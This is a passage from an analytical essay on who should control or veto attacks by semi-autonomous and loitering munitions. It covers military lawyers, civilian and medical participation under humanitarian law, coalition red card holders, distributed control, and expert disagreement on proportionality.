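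Hegseth's stated aim was to return judge advocates to advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count" (Stars and Stripes, 2026). On its face, that would put more lawyers near attacks. But the department has also moved lawyers away from that work. Ioanes (2026) reported on a Senate measure to investigate how roughly 600 military lawyers came to work as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys.

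A second review, which Hegseth ordered in May, covers the whole military legal system. The department's general counsel will oversee the review panel, which reports to Hegseth, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). Hegseth had earlier disbanded an independent 13-member panel that examined military justice and reported to Congress. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and lawyer, told Military Times that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers were slowing battlefield decisions. In early November the department was still calling a review of the military legal system "forthcoming", judging by a headline in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026).

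Other senior lawyers have since left. In July 2026 ProPublica reported the early retirement of Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who cited personal reasons. A former senior judge advocate who praised Widmar's standing declined to be named for fear of reprisal.

None of this directly removed a lawyer from a strike cell. The services' top lawyers don't advise field commanders on operations, but they oversee the recruitment and training of the lawyers who do. A brigade's legal adviser may reasonably wonder whether an unwelcome opinion would hurt her career, even though the statute protecting that opinion hasn't changed.

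Outsiders can rarely tell whether this has affected the advice. After a US strike on a Venezuelan boat killed 11 people in September 2025, Lawfare asked whether government lawyers had been available and effective throughout the chain of command. The Cipher Brief asked whether anyone had objected to an attack it criticised, and what happened to those who did. Requiring a lawyer's signature would record who agreed, but it wouldn't protect the lawyer, and leaders who can replace lawyers at will can choose one who will sign. Lawyers would need secure tenure and a protected way to record dissent before they were given a veto. Otherwise, the veto could make unlawful attacks look approved.

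### When a lawyer at the controls refuses

Suppose a brigade puts a captain from its legal office at the controls of a loitering munition. The brigade commander orders her to attack a rocket launcher parked beside a house. The captain sees two people in the yard, concludes that the harm to them would be excessive, and refuses, with ten minutes left on the munition's battery.

If the "launcher" is plainly a water tanker and nobody has linked it to the enemy, the captain must refuse, and so must a sergeant with no law degree. The captain may find it easier to explain why, but her profession gives her no special power to refuse.

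Now suppose the launcher is real and a battalion will start crossing the bridge in 20 minutes. The commander tells the captain this, and she still thinks the harm would be excessive. Reasonable commanders might disagree about the case. Under US military law, a court can infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys does so at her own risk. The captain could be court-martialed for refusing to fire, even though a statute would have protected her if she had given the same opinion as an adviser.

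The commander might then tell a sergeant to take over. If the commander may do that, the captain never had a veto. The captain's refusal still matters, because the sergeant and the commander both know that a lawyer considered the attack unlawful, and neither can later claim that nobody raised the problem.

If standing orders forbid the commander to replace the captain, the captain has a veto. The commander remains responsible for the battalion at the bridge but can't use the weapon that might protect it. She could ask another unit to strike the launcher, which would defeat the purpose of the veto. Or she could do nothing, and soldiers might die because of a disputed judgment by someone who doesn't command them.

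A better arrangement would have a trained sergeant fly the munition while the captain advises the commander. If the captain thought the attack would be clearly unlawful, she could require a pause while the case went to the division commander, who has his own lawyer. The sergeant would keep the munition circling and ditch it in a field if no answer came before the battery ran out. The captain would have a temporary veto, and the final decision would stay in the chain of command.

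People could still die if the launcher fired during the pause, before division replied, so the brigade should reserve the pause for attacks that the lawyer considers clearly unlawful. The brigade commander would decide close cases, and must hear the lawyer's advice but need not follow it. A ship's gun with seven seconds to stop a missile leaves no time for a pause, so any legal objection has to come before the ship's captain switches on automatic mode.

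### When there is no time to ask

In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's modernisation command, recalled that whenever he stood at a map board to discuss a strike, "the lawyer's always right there". He warned that commanders in future wars wouldn't have 30 seconds for that discussion. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reported that Army experiments had already used AI to pass targets from satellite images to artillery in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes, though a human still approved each order before it reached the guns.

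Murray offered no solution to the missing discussion. He thought software might have to engage a swarm of a hundred incoming drones by itself, but insisted that a human decide on any lethal attack on people. That human might be a commander or a young soldier at a gun, and Murray doubted that a lawyer would often be beside them.

Lawyers were short of time well before AI. According to the Lieber Institute article, roughly 85% of targets in the US-led campaign against Islamic State from 2014 were "dynamic", meaning that forces attacked them as opportunities or emergencies arose. Lawyers told Jones they had been woken at night to make split-second decisions on limited information. At the main US air operations centre in Qatar, the military moved the lawyers' quarters closer to the operations floor so that the lawyers could get there within minutes.

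In *Empowering Army Leaders*, a 2026 article in an Army field artillery bulletin, Major Matthew Smith proposes removing the lawyer from this sequence. Smith is a judge advocate who formerly led tank and mortar platoons. He says information now goes from a sensor to a lawyer at a command post and then to the unit that fires. He wants it to go straight from the sensor to the firing unit. This is partly for speed, but also because every radio message can help an enemy find the command post, and a brigade's lawyer is often at another headquarters.

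Smith would compensate with much more legal training for officers, especially at company level. Lawyers would run practical exercises and simulations, and the Army would set up dedicated training teams. Smith quotes a brigade commander who told a lawyer that if the lawyer did the job properly beforehand, the commander couldn't think of any question about the law of armed conflict he would need to ask during the fight.

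The proposal comes from one officer and is not Army policy. Smith acknowledges that it is in tension with the duty to keep legal advice accessible, and says he doesn't mean to abolish the lawyer's role. It would suit the case of a self-propelled gun firing from an empty field, where a trained crew leader has little to ask a lawyer. It is less suited to the launcher beside the house. Training can teach the crew leader to recognise a proportionality problem, but she will still want to destroy a launcher that threatens her friends, and she would lose the chance to hear from someone who doesn't command the attack. A brigade could let crews skip legal advice where they expect no civilian harm and keep it for the cases that go to the brigade commander.

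### Lawyers who act before the attack

Much of the law's influence already comes from work that lawyers do in advance. The ICRC's *In good faith* (2021) observes that many armed forces have built legal principles into their targeting procedures and training, so the law shapes strikes even when no lawyer is present. For example, a lawyer could draft the brigade's rule that any attack within 300 metres of a hospital needs division's approval, and the rule would then apply even while she was asleep.

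Lawyers can also set limits through weapons reviews. Under US rules, a lawyer must check whether a new or modified weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. The lawyer may also recommend restrictions on its use. These reviews are slow compared with updates to battlefield software. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the targeting software stops recognising them. Engineers could issue an update within hours, but if the change is substantial, the original legal opinion no longer covers the weapon and a central office has to review it again.

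McKee and Colclough suggest letting unit lawyers carry out preliminary reviews, delegating some decisions to lawyers at theatre level and using AI to help prioritise cases. A brigade lawyer would know the local conditions better than a distant office would. But she may not be able to tell whether software retrained to find tanks covered in tyres will also attack farm vehicles carrying tyres. She would need test results and an engineer to explain them, and she would have to advise a commander who wants the update by morning.

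Other software would help lawyers review the attacks themselves. Federal News Network interviewed Alex Heit of the AI company VISIMO and Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, about a tool they were developing with Air Force funding. It would read targeting packages (the slides and images that staff prepare for a strike) and pick out what a judge advocate needs to examine. Heit said the tool could report that a step was right under the law, but a human would then decide whether to attack. At the time of the interview, they were still working towards a proof of concept.

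A tool that finds the one slide showing a clinic could save a lawyer minutes. A software verdict that the strike is lawful is riskier, because a lawyer with 20 seconds to check it will be tempted to agree. The software also depends on what is in the package, so if the images are two hours old, it can't show that a family has since come out into the yard.

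## Civilians, contractors, medical staff and coalition representatives

An army can teach almost anyone to mark a truck and start a weapon's dive, but the law treats soldiers and civilians at the controls differently. An enemy state that captures a soldier who hit a lawful target must treat her as a prisoner of war and can't prosecute her for the attack, though it could try a civilian for murder for carrying out the same attack.

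The difference comes from two articles of Additional Protocol I. Article 43 gives members of the armed forces, except medical staff and chaplains, the right to take a direct part in hostilities. These people are combatants and are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, though not for war crimes. Article 51(3) protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who takes a direct part is a lawful target while doing so, and the enemy may then leave her out of its proportionality assessment when it attacks something nearby.

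IHL doesn't forbid civilians to take part in hostilities, so their participation isn't in itself a war crime. But IHL gives them no immunity from the criminal law of the state that captures them, and in a civil war it gives nobody that immunity.

### What counts as a direct part

The treaties don't define direct participation. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published in 2009, sets three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

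- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- It causes that harm in one step, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Its purpose is to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

The second condition matters most for semi-autonomous weapons. The ICRC gives the example of a drone attack that involves people flying the aircraft, illuminating the target, collecting data, controlling the missiles, relaying orders and commanding the operation. Few of them would cause any harm alone, but all of them take a direct part in hostilities, even if they work on another continent.

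A civilian who controls a weapon remotely directly participates in hostilities during the attack and any preparations that form part of it. If she flies one munition and then returns to other work, she regains her protection from attack, but the enemy may still prosecute her if it captures her later.

The ICRC's guidance on when civilians are directly participating in hostilities is disputed. According to the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, about forty experts took part in the project in a personal capacity. The ICRC presents the guidance as its own reading of the law, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* does not accept significant parts of it as customary law.

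The ICRC counts loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack as direct participation in hostilities, even if the aircraft won't leave until the next day and nobody has chosen the target. Some participants in the expert meetings wanted to count only recognisable and proximate preparations, such as loading a gun. There were also doubts about whether a scientist whose expertise could decide a war should keep her protection. A civilian who stays within the ICRC's limits therefore can't be sure that the enemy will consider them protected.

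### Engineers and contractors

Designing, producing and maintaining weapons is normally indirect participation in hostilities. A civilian engineer who repairs a tracking fault at a depot, for whichever units receive the software next, keeps her protection from attack. If she sits with a crew and restarts a munition's guidance so that it can attack a rocket truck, she takes a direct part in hostilities because the restart is part of that attack.

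Software updates can fall between these cases. If a civilian retrains the targeting software overnight so that a brigade can attack a column of disguised tanks at dawn, her work resembles loading the bombs, whereas a routine update for the whole army would not.

A civilian engineer may still be participating directly in hostilities if she has a soldier press the restart button, because the ICRC also counts instructing and assisting troops for a specific operation as direct participation. She runs less legal risk if she trains crews beforehand, explains what the software can't do and advises the commander when to withdraw a faulty weapon from use. A uniformed technician should do any other technical work during the attack. Programmers also influence attacks through their design choices and so share control over the weapon, but this doesn't give them a right to fire it.

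The same test applies to contractors. Most do supporting work and remain civilians, though working near soldiers and ammunition puts them at greater risk. A contractor hired to fly munitions every day might not be a civilian. The prevailing view among the ICRC's experts was that people whom a state authorises to fight for it become members of its armed forces, even if they never formally enlist. On that view, the enemy could attack the contractor at any time, including when he is off duty.

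A civilian operator might not get a soldier's immunity from prosecution. Some experts observed that fighting with a state's authority had always been regarded as legitimate, but the ICRC's conclusion covers only whom the enemy may attack. The army can remove most of the doubt by enlisting him before he operates the weapon.

US law also restricts what contractors may do. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 describes some functions as "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. A 2011 White House procurement policy letter listed combat and the command of military forces among these functions. A company therefore shouldn't hold engagement authority or supply the person who fires. The Act normally excludes gathering information and giving advice from these functions, so a contractor may watch drone video and report what it shows.

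The US test is whether a person works for the government, while the test in international humanitarian law is whether they belong to the armed forces. A Pentagon civil servant meets only the US test, so she would have no more immunity than a contractor if she controlled a munition. The same applies to a civilian legal adviser.

### Intelligence analysts

An analyst can't order or block an attack but can take a direct part in it. The ICRC counts identifying and marking targets as direct participation, along with analysing tactical intelligence and sending it to the attacking forces.

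The experts discussed a civilian woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover, so that she could show the attackers where the troops were. The relevant factor was how important her information was to carrying out the attack, and the experts compared her to a fire-control system. A civilian analyst who confirms through a camera that men are loading rockets into a truck is doing much the same thing.

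A civilian who does non-tactical intelligence work, such as studying how an enemy army supplies its rocket units with no particular attack in view, probably keeps her protection. Civilians can also assess how often targeting software mistakes farm vehicles for launchers. But an army should use a uniformed analyst to nominate or confirm the targets of tonight's strikes. Leaving the final decision to the duty officer doesn't protect a civilian analyst, because direct participation depends on what she contributes to the attack.

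### Medical staff and chaplains

Military medical staff and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects them from attack as long as they work exclusively in those roles. They may use weapons to defend themselves and their patients. They lose this protection if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian duties.

A surgeon who steers a munition into a rocket truck commits an act harmful to the enemy, even if the target is lawful. She also endangers her colleagues, because an enemy who believes that medical staff help with attacks has reason to distrust every tent marked with a red cross.

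The ICRC's 1952 commentary on the First Geneva Convention gives the use of a hospital as a military observation post as an example of an act harmful to the enemy. By the same reasoning, a medic shouldn't search a munition's video feed for launchers, even if someone else is at the controls.

Medical staff can still help planners protect people by telling them where the clinics are, which roads the ambulances use and how many patients are too ill to move. A chaplain may know that a shrine fills with families on certain evenings. Planners can use these facts to set no-fire areas without asking the medic or the chaplain to judge a target. An army that wants a doctor to operate weapons must first move her out of the medical service, and she must give up her protected status.

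### The red card holder

In a coalition, a person outside the operational chain of command can block an attack. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) draws on interviews with Danish officers to describe how this works in US-led air operations. A central US headquarters assigns targets to aircraft from several countries. Before a country's jet may strike, that country's red card holder and supporting team must approve the attack.

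A red card holder's power comes from the government that sent the aircraft. Each government sets a national mandate that defines what its forces may do, and the holder checks proposed strikes against it with help from legal and intelligence experts, as Utrecht University explains. The coalition commander can use the aircraft only on those terms. He can't overrule the holder, although he can overrule his own legal adviser.

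Governments can withhold territory as well as aircraft. In March 2003, Türkiye's parliament declined to let US troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. A red card holder may refuse the use of a base only if their government has delegated that authority.

The holder can't order an attack, choose a different target for the coalition or stop another country's aircraft from striking. The last limit mattered in Hawija, Iraq, where Dutch F-16s attacked an Islamic State bomb factory on the night of 2–3 June 2015. The explosives inside blew up, killing at least 70 civilians and damaging more than 400 buildings. Treffers (2020), in *Airwars learns that another Coalition ally had refused*, cited a senior non-Dutch military official who said at least one other country had turned the strike down. If the official was right, that country's refusal kept its own forces out of the attack but didn't prevent it.

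The Dutch holder also had the power to refuse. A Dutch defence ministry investigation, which Treffers quotes, found that planners knew the damage could exceed the formal estimate. They expected the damage to stay within the industrial complex and, at night, to affect only property. The holder judged the expected damage not excessive.

An independent commission later found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target and could not verify what the Americans told them. They also had no Dutch military lawyer present to advise the holder, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The holder had authority but lacked the information to judge the strike. The pilot was not a second safeguard either. The commission found that the pilot had no say, although the defence minister at the time had told parliament that the pilot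 could have aborted the mission, as DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reported.

Accounts differ on who held the red card. Treffers says the holder was at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar. But a later ministerial note, reported by NL Times, suggests the commander of the Dutch detachment in Jordan held it, with support from a soldier in Qatar. According to the note, the Netherlands separated the roles of commander and red card holder in 2018. The morning after the strike, the detachment commander reported no suspicion of civilian harm because he had seen no "hard evidence". If he also held the red card, he was reporting on an attack he had approved.

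### A model for a veto over semi-autonomous weapons

The red card has two features that would be useful in a veto over semi-autonomous weapons. If the holder doesn't respond, the aircraft doesn't strike. The holder also answers to a different government from the coalition commander, who can't simply replace an officer who refuses.

The second feature is hard to reproduce inside one army. A red card holder is outside the coalition's chain of command but inside a national one, and in the Dutch case may have commanded the unit that dropped the bombs. The red card is therefore a weak precedent for giving a veto to a lawyer or civilian in a brigade headquarters, where everyone ultimately answers to the same leaders. A government could create something similar by posting its own representative there with a written mandate, which might, for example, forbid attacks on targets nominated by software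 unless a national analyst has checked them. The representative would need access to the original images and someone able to interpret them, or the brigade could repeat the Dutch mistake.

The speed and number of attacks limit the model further. US Air Forces Central says crews must deal with unplanned targets in minutes, and a loitering munition may have only ten minutes of battery left. A representative facing a hundred launches a day would have to approve whole categories of attack in advance. That can be worthwhile, but the veto then limits the mission as a whole, and nobody checks the target area before each strike.

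Coalitions will also find it harder to tell whose attack it is. For example, American software might find a truck and a British drone track it, and the coalition might plan to strike it with a Danish munition. If the Danish representative refuses, the coalition can send a Polish munition instead and still guide it through Danish radio relays. A government that does not want to contribute to such attacks must make sure the mandate covers its data, software and communications as well as its weapons.

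Because a substitute is easy to find, a mistaken refusal does little harm, but a justified one is also easy to get around. At a minimum, the coalition should tell the next country it asks about the refusal and the reasons for it. Within a single army, a pause for review by a higher commander, like the one suggested for lawyers, would have to apply to every unit that could attack the target.

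## The case for sharing control among several people

The commander, the operator, the legal adviser and the red card holder each lack some of the authority or information that an attack demands.

On one view, it is a mistake to require a single human in the loop. An attack involves many decisions, made months or seconds apart, that call for different knowledge. If a rule requires a single person, an army will tend to name the last one to operate the weapon, and nobody will regulate the earlier decisions, which often matter more.

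### An air strike, person by person

Much of the evidence for this view comes from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed or talked with more than 50 military practitioners and attended targeting courses and war games. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she describes a routine planned attack in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain. The bomb is a JDAM, which steers itself by satellite to coordinates that people have chosen.

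Most of the decisions come before take-off. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, sets out NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which shows who would make them:

- *Representatives of the member states* approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores, and set limits on the campaign.
- *The joint force commander* turns their guidance into military objectives.
- *Intelligence staff* study how the enemy's forces fit together, which can take months, and pick out the compound. They also check that the intelligence is correct and that the compound does what they think it does.
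- *Legal advisers and other staff* examine whether attacking it would serve the objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement.
- *The joint force commander* hears from these advisers at a board meeting, then approves, rejects or suspends the target.
- *Weapons planners* recommend the type and number of bombs and estimate the harm to civilians.
- *The joint force commander* gives final approval and assigns the target to a subordinate command, whose planners work through similar questions in more detail.

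The pilot has little left to decide. The briefing pack contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, the estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons and the weather forecast. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the coordinates, and will probably never see the compound because of the cloud. When the risk to civilians is low, commanders may let the pilot strike without asking for approval in flight. A computer indicates the best moment, and the pilot presses the release switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

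Ekelhof calls this "distributed control". She thinks it may be better to ask whether the military organisation has meaningful human control over the critical decisions than whether the pilot does. Staff develop and approve targets before anyone considers which weapon to use, so a rule about the weapon's operator doesn't affect how they choose targets. She estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of targeting work. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019) concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

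Supporters of meaningful human control can reply that they never meant the concept so narrowly. One supporter's essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says human control includes the "systems, processes, and doctrines" that people create to manage war. Just Security's *Defining Meaningful Human Control* holds that a pilot who relies entirely on sensors to fire at an enemy beyond visual range still has meaningful control. The two sides disagree mainly about the label, since neither expects the pilot to repeat everyone else's work.

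A more serious problem is that the situation at the target can change after approval. Suppose the enemy moves forty prisoners into the compound an hour before the strike. The intelligence staff could raise the alarm, but they may have moved on to other targets, and the pilot can't see through the cloud. Many people have checked the attack, yet none of them can respond to the change. This danger is fairly small in Ekelhof's example, a fixed military site with a low risk to civilians. It is much greater for a truck in a village, so shared control there must include someone who can see the target just before the strike.

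Software is also taking over some of the work. Roorda (2015) argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* that in many situations states could lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, if the state follows steps like NATO's and humans still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes how far those steps have since changed. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and automate its targeting workflows, and Israel keeps AI-enabled databases that track thousands of targets ahead of a conflict. If one program both proposes the compound and estimates the harm, the commander loses a check that two groups of staff used to provide.

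### Judgement before the attack

The *International Law Studies* series, as Just Security summarises it, defines human control as the judgements people embed throughout a weapon's life, from its design through command decisions to how the operator guides, observes and terminates its operation. This definition would include people who never see a target list.

Designers come first because their mistakes affect every later attack. If engineers train target-recognition software on unrepresentative data, it may repeatedly misidentify the same kind of vehicle, and an operator who sees a few attacks a week may never notice the pattern. The series recommends involving lawyers from the start, because otherwise engineers will settle questions of legal compliance through technical choices, perhaps without realising it.

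Commanders embed judgement when they set limits on a mission, test a weapon in local conditions, train the unit and oversee software updates. According to the series, they don't have to write code, any more than they have to know the physics of a bullet. They do need experts who will tell them how the weapon is likely to fail.

These contributions can reinforce each other, as in the case of the faulty tracking marker that jumps between trucks under a bridge. An engineer can correct the fault in every munition, the brigade commander can forbid attacks near bridges until the correction arrives, and the operator can check the marker during each attack. But the commander and the operator can do this only if somebody tells them about the fault. The series therefore recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, where and when.

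### DiNapoli's test

Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army judge advocate, would drop the language of loops altogether. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), he agrees with other critics that people can draw the loop wherever they like. He adds that "human in the loop" sets no standard for what the human must do, so someone who isn't paying attention still counts. He also argues that the phrase distracts from design and testing, and defines people by their position relative to a machine that should be subordinate to them.

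He instead offers a baseline test, under which human control of an AI-enabled system is "generally meaningful if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

How much a person must understand about a weapon depends on their job. A soldier can fire a mortar without knowing Newtonian physics, but an army would hesitate to issue a mortar that its own developers didn't understand. DiNapoli applies the same reasoning to an analyst who asks an AI program for ten priority targets. The analyst shapes the list by how she words the request, but she only appears to control it if the program's developers don't understand how it produces its answers.

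People can shape outcomes by designing and testing the system, by operating it or by supervising it. If they are less involved in one of these, they must be more involved in another. A supervisor need not follow every attack. In DiNapoli's example, a person overseeing a swarm of drones can't watch each one, but she controls the swarm if she gets immediate feedback and can correct what it does. Definitions from the ICRC and two campaigning organisations require that people be able to intervene. DiNapoli considers that requirement too narrow and inconsistent with what states already do.

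His test has the advantage of covering software that is not itself a weapon. At a US military demonstration in 2020, one system compiled data from many sources, another turned the data into target coordinates, and a third matched targets with weapons. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not govern any of these systems.

The requirement to understand the software also partly answers an objection in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, which argues that a duty to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects adds nothing to existing law. A requirement to know how a program generates its list of targets is more specific than that duty.

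The test is less useful for deciding who should do what. It requires "a human" who can understand and shape outcomes, but leaves unclear whether two people can meet it together. An engineer may understand the recognition software but be unable to stop a dive, while the operator can stop the dive without knowing why the software selected that truck. DiNapoli's wider argument suggests that this arrangement could be enough if training and the display convey the engineer's knowledge to the operator.

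"Outcomes" is also ambiguous. DiNapoli accepts that controlling a system doesn't imply controlling each result. If a supervisor halts the swarm after it hits a bus, she has affected what happens next but hasn't protected the passengers. That limited control may be tolerable for a system that shoots down mortar rounds. Over a town, however, the duty to cancel an unlawful attack applies to each attack, and testing can't reveal whether a family will be in the yard when one happens.

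### Nine jobs for a human

Before choosing a person, an army has to decide what the person is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that policymakers who require a human rarely specify the role. The three law professors identified nine reasons for including one. They wrote about algorithms in general, from medicine to welfare, but their list transfers easily to a brigade with loitering munitions:

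| Job | Who could do it in the brigade |
|---|---|
| Correct the system's mistakes | An analyst for a misidentified truck; the operator for a late change in the street; a tester for a bias across many attacks |
| Provide resilience by taking over or stopping the system in an emergency | The operator |
| Justify the decision | The officer who approved the attack, with legal advice |
| Protect the dignity of the people affected | Whoever decides on the attack, if that person actually considers them |
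| Take the liability or censure | The commander, if she had real power over the attack |
| Stand in for other people and their values, or prove that a step took place | A government's representative in a coalition |
| Slow the process down | A legal adviser who can require a pause |
| Keep a human in a job | Anyone, since the aim is to preserve the job |
| Link the system to its users | A trained operator or technician |

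One person can do several of these jobs, and Crootof and colleagues say people often do. But some of the jobs conflict. Someone serving as an emergency stop should act within seconds, while someone meant to slow the process should make others wait. The person who takes the blame needs authority over the attack, while the person who corrects a misidentified truck needs good images and the skill to interpret them. If an army gives all these jobs to the operator, she will do some of them badly.

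Even a single job may need more than one reviewer. Crootof and her colleagues describe software that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Of the findings that a human had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the comparison is rough, but the reviewers clearly let many errors through.

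### When each relies on the other

The main objection to sharing control is that everyone may assume someone else has checked, so that each person does a small part of the work properly but nobody controls the whole.

Something similar happened aboard the US destroyer *John S. McCain* on 21 August 2017. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let one steering station take control from another. The screens showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed it was the wrong one. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit a tanker, killing ten sailors. According to DiNapoli, federal investigators later found that the system's design had made the crew's errors more likely. The helmsmen shared control without knowing who had it, which is a different problem from relying on each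 other's checks.

Extra checks help only if people make them independently. If two people each miss one danger in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same danger about once in a hundred times. But if each takes less care because the other is there, and misses four in ten, both will miss the same danger 16 times in a hundred, compared with 10 for one careful person working alone.

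In a hypothetical case, a brigade plans to destroy a warehouse where the enemy assembles drones. On Monday an analyst studies images of the building, confirms its use and ticks a box marked "target checked". She hasn't looked for civilians because she expects the planner who estimates harm to do that closer to the attack. On Wednesday the planner enters zero for expected civilian casualties. He hasn't looked at new images because he thinks the tick means the analyst found nobody there.

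On Tuesday, two families who had lost their homes moved into the back of the warehouse. The brigade commander sees a tick and a zero, and approves the attack. The operator's camera shows only a roof, and the munition kills five members of the families.

Another officer who read the same form would have approved it too. The brigade has to change the procedure so that each decision has a named person in charge, a record and a rule for handling disagreements.

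The brigade replaces the single box with two questions and names a person to answer each. The analyst must answer what the building is for, the planner must answer who is in or near it, and neither may answer for the other.

Each answer is recorded with a name, a time and the images it was based on. The planner may not enter zero unless someone has looked at the building within the past two hours. On Wednesday he would have found that the newest image was from Monday and asked for a drone to fly past. If the drone had shown nothing useful, he would have had to write "unknown", and the commander could not have mistaken a lack of information for an empty building.

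If the analyst and the planner disagree, the attack waits until the brigade commander has heard them both and decided. For example, the analyst may see washing on a line and think people live there, while the planner thinks it has hung there for months. A missing answer counts as a refusal. After launch, the operator can still break off the attack without permission.

Records also help an army identify the cause of a mistake. DiNapoli imagines a commander who sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. Perhaps many men in the area fitted the description, the software mistook yellow for blue, or the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander. The fault could therefore lie with the commander and her intelligence staff, the designers or the trainers. DiNapoli notes that an investigation has to start from traceability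 and record-keeping.

Someone must also be responsible for the procedure as a whole. The brigade commander is the obvious choice because she can give orders to both the analyst and the planner. Whenever her staff change the form or automate a step, she should check that someone is still assigned to answer each question. So shared control still depends on a commander, as it does in NATO's procedure, where many people contribute but one commander approves each target.

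If the procedure adds three minutes to each attack and the brigade launches a hundred munitions a day, the staff will spend five hours a day on it. The brigade can reserve the full procedure for attacks on buildings and populated areas, and use a shorter one for a gun in an empty field.

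## Whether training and rank improve decisions, and what speed does to them

A three-minute check of each attack helps only if the people doing it judge well and get the full three minutes. Armies usually try to ensure good judgement by choosing people with more legal training, experience or rank. Two groups of researchers have tested how much legal training and experience help.

### Experts who disagree about the number

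*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) gave the same two wartime cases to 289 academics, 234 military officers and 960 members of the American public. The academics came from 11 countries and had published on the ethics or law of war. The officers were American and Israeli and had served for about 17 years on average.

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), the Hebrew report on the experiment, describes two cases, an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and an attack on a fairly small air base. The researchers told participants that no attack that did less harm would achieve the same result. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could allow the attack only if no civilians would die, allow it for almost any number of civilian deaths, name the highest number of deaths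 they would accept, or decline to answer.

The academics and officers chose the two extremes less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood proportionality as a balance. But those who gave a number disagreed widely.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 deaths | 50–500 | 50 deaths | 15–100 |
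| Officers | 50 deaths | 30–200 | 50 deaths | 20–100 |
| US public | 47.5 deaths | 10–100 | 40 deaths | 12–100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would accept no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would accept 500 or more. The academics were no more consistent than the officers when spread is measured as the interquartile range divided by the median. That ratio was 3.6 for the academics and 3.4 for the officers for the headquarters, and 1.7 and 1.6 for the air base.

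The researchers proposed that a group's judgements should count as reliable only if its ratio was no higher than 1. They split the academics and officers by nationality, and none of the resulting groups met that standard. Non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers did worst, with 5.43 for the same target.

Within the groups, academics in law answered much like those in philosophy or political science, and combat experience made little difference among officers. Nationality mattered more, with American academics and officers naming higher numbers than their foreign counterparts. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes the Israeli officers as less tolerant of civilian deaths than the Americans.

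The officers did better than the academics and the public on a test of bias. Before naming their own limit, some participants had to say whether an attack that would kill 30 civilians was allowed. This arbitrary figure influenced the answers of the academics and the public. The order of the two cases also affected the academics' answers. The researchers found neither effect among the officers.

Two of the researchers concluded that experts can reliably recognise clearly excessive harm but cannot reliably settle less clear cases. That fits giving a lawyer the power to pause a clearly unlawful attack better than giving them a veto over close cases. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance at all. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character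 rather than from a rule or a calculation.

The Israeli law professor Amichai Cohen, who wrote a response to the experiment, thinks it focuses on the wrong source of protection for civilians. He thinks the rule protects them mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings where possible and investigate afterwards. He would leave the decision to whoever in the military knows most about the attack's likely effect on civilians, as far as its urgency allows. On that view, an army should choose the best-informed person even if someone else is better qualified.

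An army could also remove the disagreement by setting a threshold for expected civilian deaths, as some forces have done with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". With a cut-off of ten, every lawyer in the brigade would give the same answer about an attack expected to kill twelve civilians. But the people who set the cut-off would have faced the same question that divided the experts. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, also warns that such figures can reduce a legal and ethical judgement to a calculation, especially when software applies them quickly and at scale.

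### Judging an attack by how it ended

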